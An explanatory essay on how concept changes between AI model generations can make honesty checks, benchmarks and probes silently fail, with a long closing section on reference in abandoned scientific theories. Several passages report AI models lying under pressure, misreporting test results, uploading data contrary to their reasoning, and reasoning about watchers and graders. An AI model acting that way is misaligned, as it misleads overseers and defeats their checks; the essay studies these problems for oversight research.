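# Ontology Shift Between AI Model Generations and the Meaning of Honest Reports

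## Models, their successors, and what it means to report honestly

An ontology shift is a change in the concepts AI models use to represent the world, from one model to its successor. Interest in it comes mainly from a concern about honesty. People question AI systems in their own words and use the same words to test whether the answers are honest. If a newer model's concepts no longer line up with those words, its "yes" or "no" may not correspond to anything it believes, even though the test still produces scores.

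Philosophers of science faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, when they asked what becomes of statements made in the vocabulary of a discarded theory. AI developers face a more practical version because they replace their models often and want the checks they built for one model to work on the next.

### Representations, latents and ontologies

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. When the model reads a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Sometimes a pattern in the activations reliably tracks a feature of the text or the world, such as the language of a sentence or the mood of a speaker. Researchers call such a pattern an internal representation of that feature.

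A latent is a quantity that a model represents internally but nobody observes directly. For example, a technician who sees a cloudy broth and counts colonies on a plate infers contamination to explain both. A model that predicts such observations well will probably have a variable that plays a similar role, but that variable need not match the human concept of contamination. When researchers speak of a model's beliefs, they mean, roughly, the internal states on which its predictions and choices depend, without taking a position on whether the model is conscious.

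In philosophy, ontology is the branch of metaphysics that deals with what exists. In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a person, theory or model uses to represent the world. Two ontologies can differ without causing problems. For example, one navigator may give a ship's position by latitude and longitude and another by distance and bearing from a lighthouse, but each can convert the other's figures exactly. The term "ontology shift" refers to a change that causes problems because some of the old concepts have no exact counterpart in the new ontology.

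### The contaminated sample

A biology laboratory screens its samples by asking a model, "Is this sample contaminated?" The predecessor model has one internal variable for contamination, c, which is high when the sample contains something that shouldn't be there. Honesty is easy to define for this model. It should say yes when c is high and no when c is low.

The laboratory then installs a successor that predicts its measurements better but has no variable c. The successor tracks how much foreign genetic material a sample holds, whether the cells that carried the material are alive, and how the material would react with the chemicals of the next procedure. These variables interact, since dead cells can ruin one kind of test without affecting another. A technician then gives the successor a sample full of DNA from dead bacteria. It correctly and confidently predicts that a culture plate will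 stay empty and that a sensitive genetic test will give a false signal. It represents every relevant fact, but it has no variable for whether the sample is contaminated.

Every sensible reading of the question gives the same result on a sterile sample or one thick with live mould, so the difficulty shows up only in the cases between. The example is also an easy one, because the successor's variables have English names and the staff could learn to ask about live cells and stray DNA separately. A real successor's variables might have no short description in any human language. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AI systems could work natively with good representations of domains that people do not understand natively. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose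 intuitive grasp of proteins they rate far above any human's.

Concepts can change between models in ways other than one splitting into several, and what the successor should tell the technician is a separate question.

### Two kinds of successor

How much a successor shares with its predecessor depends a good deal on how developers made it. Fine-tuning starts from the predecessor's weights and adjusts them with more training. Distillation trains the successor to imitate the predecessor's outputs. Training from scratch starts from random weights, usually with new data and often with a new design, so the two models may have little in common beyond some of their training data.

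At a given layer, a model's activations for a word form a list of d numbers. A fine-tuned successor normally keeps the same d and starts out with the same meaning for each position in the list, so a tool that reads the predecessor's activations will run on the successor, though its output may no longer mean anything. A successor trained from scratch may have a different d, and then the tool will not run. Even if d is the same, the tenth number in one model has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other.

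Distilled models are an intermediate case. The student imitates its teacher's behaviour, but its internal layout comes from its own starting weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, made several small reasoning models by fine-tuning models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on text written by its own larger model, R1. Much of their behaviour therefore comes from R1, although their weights started as those of Llama or Qwen models.

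Gradual improvement in AI models' abilities does not imply that their concepts also change gradually. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort increase gradually, so developers can test safety methods and correct them along the way. That may well be true, but a freshly trained model could be only slightly better than its predecessor at predicting a laboratory's measurements and still compute its predictions from quite different variables.

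### Honesty and truthfulness

Honesty is saying what one believes, and truthfulness is saying what is true. A model can be honest but wrong, as when it cites a nonexistent reference that it judges to be real, a case described in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The citation is false, but the model has reported its judgment faithfully. The laboratory's predecessor can instead be truthful but dishonest. In this case, a technician has swapped two labels, so c is high for a sample that is actually clean. The manager makes clear in the prompt that they want the batch shipped, and the model answers that the sample is clean, which is true but not what it believes.

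Xiao and colleagues turn the distinction into a definition that a software tester could apply. Let F(x) be 1 when the situation x calls for faithful reporting, and 0 when it does not, as in a party game where players are supposed to bluff. For any proposition p, let S(j, p) be 1 if the model's judgment j affirms p and 0 if it denies p, and let S(y, p) be the same for the model's output y. The model commits an "honesty bug" when F(x) = 1 and there is some p for which S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p). Here j is the judgment the model holds when it makes its final claim, so changing its mind while reasoning does not count as an honesty bug.

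The definition restricts the variable p to propositions on which both the judgment and the output take a determinate stance. This is sensible for ordinary testing because it keeps hints, omissions and differences in confidence from making the verdict unclear. In the case of the successor and the dead bacteria, however, S(j, p) arguably has no value for "this sample is contaminated". The successor can then answer yes or no, and neither answer is an honesty bug under the definition. The test no longer covers the concept of contamination, but its result looks the same as it would for good behaviour.

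### How testers check for honesty

An honesty check is any test of whether a model's report matches its belief. Testers used several kinds in 2025 and 2026, and each one assumes that the question is about a fixed concept.

In the simplest test, the tester asks a question whose answer they already know. This tests truthfulness, and it tests honesty only when the tester has good reason to think the model knows the answer too, so such tests rely on widely documented facts. The answer key depends on the fixed concept. In the laboratory example, someone must have marked each sample contaminated or clean beforehand, and how they marked the sample of dead bacteria depends on what they meant by "contaminated".

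Other tests compare a model's statements with and without pressure. The best-known, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), elicits a model's belief, then puts the model in a situation that encourages a falsehood and checks for a contradiction. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, a 2025 paper that uses the benchmark, counts more than 1,500 examples in six categories. One category tests whether a model that has already told a falsehood will stand by it, and another pressures the model to make up statistics.

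MASK records a model's beliefs separately from its statements, so it can score accuracy and honesty separately, and the two scores differ. Across 27 models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and the computing power used in training, but greater scale did not reduce deliberate falsehoods. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty, and that a small Qwen model was less accurate than a Llama model of about the same size (50% against 64%) but somewhat more honest (60% against 56%). Although these models are now old, on this evidence a developer who replaces a model with a larger one can expect more correct beliefs but has no particular reason to expect more faithful reports of them.

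This kind of comparison requires the neutral and pressured answers to concern the same proposition. The scoring in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes this requirement explicit by counting an item towards honesty only if the belief and the statement each come out as one of two set answers. Suppose the laboratory's successor says "contaminated" when asked neutrally and "clean" when the manager mentions that the batch is going to a customer who will only culture it. With the predecessor, that would be a lie. The successor's transcript would look identical, but its answer might be a lie, or the mention of culturing might have changed what the question was sensibly about.

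Consistency tests have the same weakness, and it is easier to see there. The tester rewords a question or changes its setting, and states in advance whether the answer should change. "Is this sample contaminated?" and "Is this sample clean?" should get opposite answers, which assumes that the two words describe opposite values of a single variable. Xiao and colleagues treat an inconsistency only as a candidate honesty bug, since a model may have changed its judgment for good reason. Where a tester can get the model's written reasoning, they prefer to use it as evidence, for example when a model notes in its reasoning that one test in a suite failed and then reports that all of them passed. That works when the model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning about the same claim it makes in its report. The reasoning can also be a poor guide to what a model does. They cite a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next,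 an Alibaba model, tried to upload data to an outside address although it had described answering without any tools in its reasoning.

Probes avoid the model's words altogether. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect a concept, while the model itself stays unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to look for sabotage and deception, gives a typical recipe. The researchers read the activations h(x) for a transcript x at six depths in the network, from about a third of the way through to nine-tenths. At each depth the simplest of their probes computes a score

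s(x) = w · h(x) / κ + b

where κ is a fixed scale, and w (a list of d numbers) and b are what the probe learns. Each training transcript carries a label y, which is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise, and training picks w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s(x))). That quantity is small when the score is large and has the same sign as the label. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a transcript lies along it.

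Probes can work well on larger models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports on probes trained to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models and their DeepSeek variants. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on the reasoning variants. The paper also reports about 20 directions that encode deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. So even when a model plainly has a concept, treating it as a single internal variable can be a convenient simplification, as it is with the predecessor's c.

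A probe gets its fixed concept from the labels, because somebody has to sort the transcripts into falsehoods and the rest, or the samples into contaminated and clean, before training starts. Training always returns some w, so if the laboratory trains a probe on the successor with its old labels, it will get whichever mixture of variables best reproduces them, with no warning that the successor lacks the concept.

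### Models that build and check their successors

People share a growing part of the work of building and examining new models with the models themselves, so they cannot always settle what a question means by asking one another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from about 1% early in the year, though none of the work ran fully autonomously, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude models produced the ratings, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the figure is itself a model's report, made using categories that people drew up.

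OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the work of AI agents in its research organisation at 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This figure measures running time, which is a rough guide to what the agents achieved. People there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Models do some of the checking as well. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post from Anthropic, describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they go in. Like the laboratory's question about its sample, "Does this change introduce a security flaw?" calls for a yes or no about a human category from a model that may not sort code that way. Shah and colleagues expect this kind of dependence on models to grow. Their plan uses AI for part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems,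 and they allow that AI may take on more of the safety work if progress speeds up.

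## How concepts change from one model to the next

An ontology shift requires a change in the concepts themselves, and most differences between a model and its successor leave the old concepts unchanged. A question such as "Is this sample contaminated?" can keep its meaning even as the successor learns new facts, makes fewer mistakes and rearranges its activations.

### What counts as a shift

In a situation x, an old concept takes the value c(x), and the successor's variables take the list of values b(x). The old concept has an exact counterpart if two conditions hold. First, some function f satisfies f(b(x)) = c(x) in every situation where people had settled how the concept applies. Second, no equally natural function matches c(x) in all those situations but disagrees with f in another. An ontology shift has happened when at least one old concept has no exact counterpart.

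The restriction to settled cases matters because the predecessor's variable c returns a number for any input, including dead bacteria. If the predecessor trained only on sterile and mouldy samples, its number for dead bacteria is accidental, and the successor need not reproduce it.

A model can learn new facts without changing its concepts. A successor might keep c and learn that broth from one supplier often arrives with mould in it. It will then answer yes for more samples, but the meaning of the question will be the same. Ordinary error isn't a change of concept either. If a model has c and overlooks a faint mould colony, it is wrong, and a better photograph would correct the error. With the dead bacteria, by contrast, the technician can run every test the laboratory owns, find that the successor predicted each result correctly, and still not know whether to write "contaminated" on the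 label.

A change of encoding is also harmless, as with the two navigators' ways of giving a ship's position. If the successor stores contamination as 5 − 2c, or spreads it over forty activations, f can undo the change, and the question in English still works.

Models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without any change in their concepts. For example, an image classifier trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs can learn to tell them apart by colour, and it will then label a white cat as a dog. More varied training pictures would have prevented this mistake, whereas preventing an ontology shift means constraining which variables the successor learns.

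### Six kinds of change

Suppose the laboratory tests each new model on 200 archived samples that its staff labelled contaminated or clean. Four of the samples contain only dead bacteria, and the staff labelled those contaminated.

The successor that tracks stray DNA and live cells separately has split the old concept. If it answers the question based on live cells, it agrees with the staff on 196 samples and scores 98%, which the laboratory will probably read as a slightly less accurate model. If it answers based on DNA, it scores 100% and nobody notices the change. Not every split is a shift, though. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports that in the small versions a single neuron (a unit that outputs one number) covers many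 kinds of car, while in larger versions it differentiates into neurons for many specific cars. The concept "car" presumably survives that change, because one can recover it by checking whether any of the car neurons is active.

A successor may instead merge concepts that its predecessor kept separate. If its only job is to predict which batches will fail, it might have a single variable for unusable samples, covering mould, overheating and the wrong reagent. No function of that variable recovers contamination, since the variable has the same value for an overheated sterile sample and a mouldy one. The archive exposes the problem only if it includes overheated samples. It would be easier to ask "Did this sample overheat?" as well as whether it is contaminated, because the two questions would always get the same answer.

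The successor may instead keep one variable but change what it covers. Suppose contamination used to mean any foreign organism and now means anything that alters a test result. Traces of detergent now count, and a few harmless skin bacteria don't. The check then produces some false alarms and some misses, which are easy to mistake for noise.

A concept can also disappear. The successor might predict the laboratory's measurements from handling records alone (which incubator, which shift, how long out of the refrigerator) and represent nothing about what is in the tube. It will still answer the question, because it was trained on a lot of text in which people answer similar questions, and its yes or no will track what a technician would probably say. These answers could score very well because technicians wrote the answer key.

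Adding a concept leaves the old ones intact, so it is not by itself an ontology shift. The contamination question works as before, and the check correctly shows no change. But the successor may truthfully report that a sample is clean while predicting that the batch will fail for a reason that has no name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) offers a possible real case, the 37th move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and the paper suggests that it may have come from a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand.

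Finally, a successor may keep a word but change what it applies to. After training on customer complaints, it may start calling anything a customer would send back "contaminated". It may still have the variable c but no longer use that word for it. Checking against the archive would reveal a large change, unless the staff had relabelled the samples with the model's help. A researcher's label for part of a network can stop fitting in a similar way. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

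### Model splintering

People who worry about AI systems' goals have known this problem for some time as an "ontological crisis." According to a page on the discussion site LessWrong, this happens when an agent's model of reality changes and its goals no longer refer to anything in the new model. The standard human example is a believer who loses faith in God. The page also describes a 2011 paper in which Peter de Blanc proposed a method for mapping an artificial agent's old ontology onto its new one, so that its goals could carry over.

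Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the term "model splintering" for the more general case, where moving to a new and better model leaves an old concept undermined or underdefined. The examples in Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* include the move from Aristotle's elements and natural motions to Newton's forces, and then to curved space-time and quantum mechanics. Another is a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist of the 1980s, who did not have to choose between these loyalties until Yugoslavia broke up.

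Armstrong describes a model as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is valid, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. For the ideal gas law, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and the environments are ordinary conditions. A refinement M* covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the space the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. A map q takes environments in the new model back to their old descriptions, here by dropping the extra feature.

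Let R be a yes/no concept defined on the old features. A version R* on the new features is a "refactoring" of R if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every environment e that has an old description. The concept splinters when two simple, natural refactorings disagree on some of the new environments.

The laboratory's case fits this neatly. Let g, v and r be 1 or 0 according to whether a sample holds foreign DNA, holds live cells, and would react in the next procedure. In all the samples behind the old labels, the three were either all 0 or all 1. Any weighted mixture

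R* = αg + βv + γr, with α + β + γ = 1

therefore reproduces the old labels perfectly. For the dead bacteria, if the next procedure is the sensitive genetic test, g = 1, v = 0 and r = 1, so R* = α + γ = 1 − β. Put all the weight on live cells and the sample is clean. Put none there and it's contaminated. Equal weights give two-thirds. More old labels of the same kind would not help at all.

Extra detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the successor distinguishes five degrees of cloudiness where its predecessor had two, and every contaminated sample falls in the cloudiest three, all the sensible refactorings still agree.

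The word "natural" is the weak point in the definition. The rule "contaminated means holding live cells, except in sample 4,071" also fits the old labels, and one can rule it out only by preferring simple rules. But which rules are simple depends on the features one starts with. Armstrong concedes that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is temperature or the difference from standard temperature. It is probably better to treat splintering as a matter of degree.

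Armstrong's most useful result for a series of models is that natural translations don't chain together. Suppose a first model's only feature is foreign DNA, and it was trained where DNA and live cells always occur together. When the laboratory starts using it on more varied samples, "contaminated" carries over as "has foreign DNA", because the model has no other feature to attach it to. A second model, with features for both DNA and live cells, inherits that meaning just as naturally. But translating the original labels directly to the second model gives two equally good readings, "has foreign DNA" and "has live cells". The intermediate step therefore settled the meaning without anyone deciding it. Armstrong advises checking for splintering against the original training situation, which suggests that a laboratory shouldn't validate each model only against the one before.

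### Lower-level, higher-level and messy

Splintering happens to one concept at a time, but a whole ontology can also fail to line up with ours. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts with an AI whose concepts are lower-level than people's, as when people think in terms of solid objects and the AI thinks in terms of atoms. The well-known puzzle about a diamond described atom by atom is an example of this mismatch. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find such cases useful as simple examples but don't consider a deep physical mismatch very likely.

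An AI's concepts could also be higher-level than ours. One example is a system that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about ideas and society, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. It should still be good at predicting what individuals say, so its answers about people might sound normal.

ARC's researchers are "by far most worried" about messy mismatches, where no one could cleanly describe the new model's concepts as higher- or lower-level than the old model's, or perhaps recognise them as abstractions at all. In the laboratory, a lower-level successor might track molecules, and a higher-level one might track something like bad weeks in the supply chain. In a messy mismatch, the information relevant to contamination might be spread across thousands of activations that also serve other purposes, with no short way to describe what any group of them tracks.

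They illustrated this with the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could not recognise many others. They allowed that such models might think mostly in human concepts that nobody had yet located. The ranking is a judgement about what could turn up, and there is now rather more evidence for assessing it.

### Odd words in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Much of their training is reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task but does not necessarily reward writing those steps in ordinary English. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, tracks some words through that training in the reasoning model o3. Early on, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more, and more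 of those uses referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt that might be monitoring or grading the model. Finding these words took extensive manual review. Terms such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which appear in degenerate stretches of reasoning, are easier to spot.

This is good evidence that what a word covers can change during a single training run, but it isn't evidence of a concept that people lack, because monitors and graders are familiar.

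Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, disagree about how much to read into the odder passages. One, who worked on the o3 research, says that training for capability alone produces significant drift in meaning, and that the endlessly repeated words came almost entirely from later safety training. Another finds o3 stranger than any other lab's models, including more capable ones, and suspects a quirk in how OpenAI trained it. The disagreement depends on why other models' reasoning is easier to read. If their developers trained them to write clearly, the readable transcripts are weak evidence of what happens by default. The second commenter objects that anyone can explain away a readable model by invoking unseen training pressure, which is a fair complaint as long as developers don't disclose how they trained their models.

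One commenter also suggests that a model trained on its predecessor's written reasoning will pick up the predecessor's odd vocabulary, and guesses that this happened between o3 and the GPT-5 models. Only OpenAI could confirm it. A system card quoted in the same thread reports that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense where an English word would have gone, so this looks mostly like a change in how the models write their concepts.

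Redefining a word doesn't fully remove its old meaning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests of QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, on a classic block-stacking puzzle with the actions and conditions renamed. Accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 0.47 depending on the new names. It was lowest when the names suggested reversible pairs such as "open/close" or a coherent alternative subject such as gardening, and higher when the names didn't fit together. The words' usual meanings seem to have interfered even though the puzzle had given them new ones.

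Written reasoning also shows less of what models do than it used to. Lindsey notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's written vocabulary could stay the same while the variables behind it changed.

### How readable the neurons are

Looking inside the network avoids that limitation, and recent results are encouraging for people who hope that models share our concepts. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied. Cammarata credits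 better tools and newer models for the difference, so some of the mess that researchers saw in earlier networks probably came from their tools. That weakens ARC's illustration somewhat.

The 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, and Cammarata offers it only as a rough guide. The weak activations matter most for ontology shift. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. "Titanic" is a sensible label, but the neuron's boundary differs from that of the human concept, and a yes/no check goes wrong on borderline inputs. Hewitt and colleagues had made the same point about a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017. They would give such a neuron a new name, as a reminder that it represents a machine concept that overlaps with a human one.

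*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. However, "concept" can apply loosely. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

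The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), includes a case study in which fine-tuning reused neuron functions that the model had learned in its original training. This is reassuring about fine-tuned successors, but it leaves open what happens when developers train a successor from scratch. Answering that question requires comparing the features of two separate models.

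A model's judgement can also be hard to describe even when each neuron involved has a clear meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire kept only the most active neurons in one model, about 8% of them for each word or piece of a word, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron had a plain English label, a judgement that depends on thousands of them could have no short description, and a messy mismatch might well look like that.

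All these measurements come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers. The examples also tend to be things people already have words for, such as cars, ships and names. Concepts that people lack should be most common where models outperform them, as in chess, where researchers have extracted new concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the remaining gap between human and machine concepts, though others expect it to close as models grow.

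## When a statement in abandoned vocabulary is true or false

Scientists have replaced their concepts many times, leaving behind statements made with the old ones. Philosophers' arguments about whether those statements are true mostly concern reference, the relation between a word and what it names. Sentences containing a word from an old theory can be true or false in the ordinary way if the word names something, but their truth is much less clear if it names nothing or if nothing determines what it names.

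### Dephlogisticated air

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with a substance they called phlogiston. On their theory, wood burns because it contains phlogiston, which it gives off into the air. Air can absorb only so much of it, which is why a candle under a glass jar goes out. They thought metals contained phlogiston too, and that roasting a metal drove it out and left a powdery "calx". Heating the calx with charcoal put the phlogiston back and restored the metal.

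In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas in which, according to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared, charcoal glowed brighter and suffocated mice revived. Priestley reasoned that the gas was air with unusually little phlogiston, which left room for more, so he called it dephlogisticated air. Antoine Lavoisier explained the same results by oxygen, a gas that burning things take from the air. Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's case for Lavoisier. Kitcher argues that neither theory clearly fitted the evidence better at first, but that in the 1780s weighing the substances before and after the reactions showed that burning absorbs something.

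Chemists now agree that phlogiston does not exist and that the gas Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen. Was the sentence "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion" false because no air has ever lost phlogiston, true because Priestley was talking about oxygen, or neither?

Each answer has a problem. If the sentence is false because its subject doesn't exist, then "Dephlogisticated air puts out candles" is false for the same reason, although Priestley's experiments clearly supported the first sentence over the second. If it is true, chemists can apparently state truths using a name whose definition nothing satisfies. If it is neither, Priestley's best-known discovery was not, strictly speaking, true when he announced it.

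### Meaning from the whole theory

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who both published on the subject in 1962, doubted that anyone could translate all of a theory's statements into the language of its successor. They called such pairs of theories "incommensurable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the word to Greek mathematics, where it described lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

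They argue that the terms of a theory get their meanings from one another. A chemist learned "phlogiston", "calx" and "air" together, as parts of one explanation, and a large enough change in that explanation changes what all of them mean. Sometimes it also changes what they apply to. Followers of Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and followers of Copernicus did the reverse. Feyerabend called two theories incommensurable when nobody could define the main concepts of one in the basic terms of the other, or link them to those terms by a true empirical statement.

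*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) quotes a passage in which Kuhn applied the argument to mass. Restricting Einstein's equations to low speeds gives equations that look like Newton's laws. But Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can turn into energy, so Kuhn concluded that the derived equations are not really Newton's laws.

Kuhn held that incommensurable theories can still be compared, and he later narrowed his claim of incommensurability. On the later version, translation fails only for small groups of interdefined terms that sort the same objects into conflicting kinds. Most of Priestley's laboratory notes would then be translatable into Lavoisier's vocabulary, which also had words for things like candles and mice, but "dephlogisticated air" would not.

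Donald Davidson's 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* attacked the more extreme version of the idea, on which some speakers have concepts so unlike ours that we could translate none of their sentences, yet many of those sentences are true. Davidson asked what "true" could mean here. We explain when a foreign sentence is true by stating the condition in our own language, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and this already translates the sentence. Without any translation, we don't understand what it would be for the sentences to be true, and we have little reason to think they describe the world.

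Davidson was also sceptical of partial failures of translation. To work out what speakers' words mean, an interpreter has to assume that they are right about most ordinary things. When they then say something odd, nothing forces the interpreter to conclude that they have a different concept rather than a different belief.

In reply, Howard Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* (1991) argues that only the special vocabularies of the two theories fail to translate into each other. Both vocabularies belong to a natural language such as English, so anyone can explain in English what phlogiston was supposed to be, even though modern chemistry has no equivalent term. This seems a good answer. Davidson's argument is strong against a wholly alien set of concepts, but the phlogiston case is much more local, and the people who disagreed about it could read each other's papers.

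Norton questions a different step, the inference from a change of theory to a change of reference. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. Dividing gives 10.2, but the bag must hold a whole number of coins, so the slightly wrong measurement still leads to the right answer, ten. Norton argues that reference tolerates errors in the same way when the possible referents differ widely. Geocentrists and Copernicans disagreed about whether the earth moves, but "earth" could only refer to the one body they all stood on. When the possible referents differ only slightly, as mathematical functions do, a small change in the description picks out a different one.

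Norton counts mass among the cases with well-separated candidates, since Newton's theory and relativity assign the same mass to the moon at low speeds. But relativity contains two quantities that could each be Newton's mass, so mass is a less clear example than the earth. Norton also expects people's views on how well separated the candidates are to follow their prior views on whether science describes an independent reality, so framing the dispute this way probably won't settle it.

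### Names as descriptions

If a term gets its meaning from a theory, it should be possible to write the meaning down. Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis did this by treating theoretical terms as disguised descriptions. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, illustrates the method with atoms. They are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own species of them, and they combine in simple whole-number ratios. "Atom" then means whatever satisfies those conditions. In symbols, let T(x) be the conditions with x in place of the term F. Then

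F = the one x such that T(x)

and a simple sentence S(F) is true when exactly one thing satisfies T and that thing also satisfies S. The conditions have to use some words that speakers already understand. In Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) these can be any older words at all, and they need not describe observations.

On this account, people can stop believing a theory without changing what its terms mean. Papineau points out that we use "phlogiston" in its original sense when we deny that phlogiston exists. This is a serious problem for the view that every change of theory changes the meanings of the theory's terms.

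The account also makes Priestley's sentence "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion" false if the definition of "dephlogisticated air" includes the claim that phlogiston exists. Nothing satisfies the description of phlogiston, and Papineau counts simple sentences containing an empty term as false, though "There is no phlogiston" is true. "Dephlogisticated air puts out candles" is false for the same reason, so the account does not distinguish Priestley's discovery from its opposite.

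It is also hard to say which of a theory's assumptions belong in the definition. Papineau allows that some definitely do, some definitely don't, and others are undecided. This vagueness is usually harmless because the same thing fits the definition with or without the undecided assumptions. Scientists may argue about whether having a nucleus is part of the meaning of "atom", but all atoms have nuclei, so the word names the same things either way.

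Sometimes the vagueness does matter. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and that electricity was a fluid too. Neither is, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau doubts that any fact about the world or about earlier usage required this difference. He suggests that it depended on whether the scientists who revised each theory wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. If so, the truth of some old statements depends partly on later scientific politics. Papineau does not think this threatens realism about science, since the politics only determines how people make precise a word that had turned out to be vague.

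### Names as causal links

Hilary Putnam's causal theory supports the opposite verdict on Priestley's sentence. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argues against the traditional doctrine that a word's meaning is a concept that determines what the word applies to. In his best-known thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that resembles water in all everyday respects but has a different chemical formula. The inhabitants may have the same thoughts about their liquid as we have about ours, but their word "water" names a different substance because they attached it to the stuff around them. On this view, once someone attaches a word to a sample, later speakers continue to use it to name that kind of thing, even if everyone's beliefs about the kind are wrong.

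If Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to name the gas in his jar, the phrase referred to oxygen, and the sentence was true when he wrote it. Lavoisier could then disagree with him about the same gas, which largely resolves Kuhn's communication problem.

"Phlogiston" poses a problem because nobody had a sample of it. Putnam and Saul Kripke suggested that speakers can name an unobservable thing as whatever causes certain observable effects. But something does cause combustion, so "phlogiston" would then name it. Papineau objects that the causal theory threatens to make "phlogiston" name de-oxygenated gas, and "spirit possession" name a psychological disturbance. Sankey argues more generally that if a theoretical term named whatever caused an effect, it could fail to name anything only if the effect were bogus or had no cause. Yet chemists concluded that phlogiston does not exist without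 ever doubting that things burn.

Samples don't fully determine what a word refers to either. Someone who points at a tiger and introduces the word "tiger" might be naming tigers, mammals or vertebrates. Physicists also introduced "positron", "neutrino" and "quark" as names for hypothetical things before they had any experimental trace to point at.

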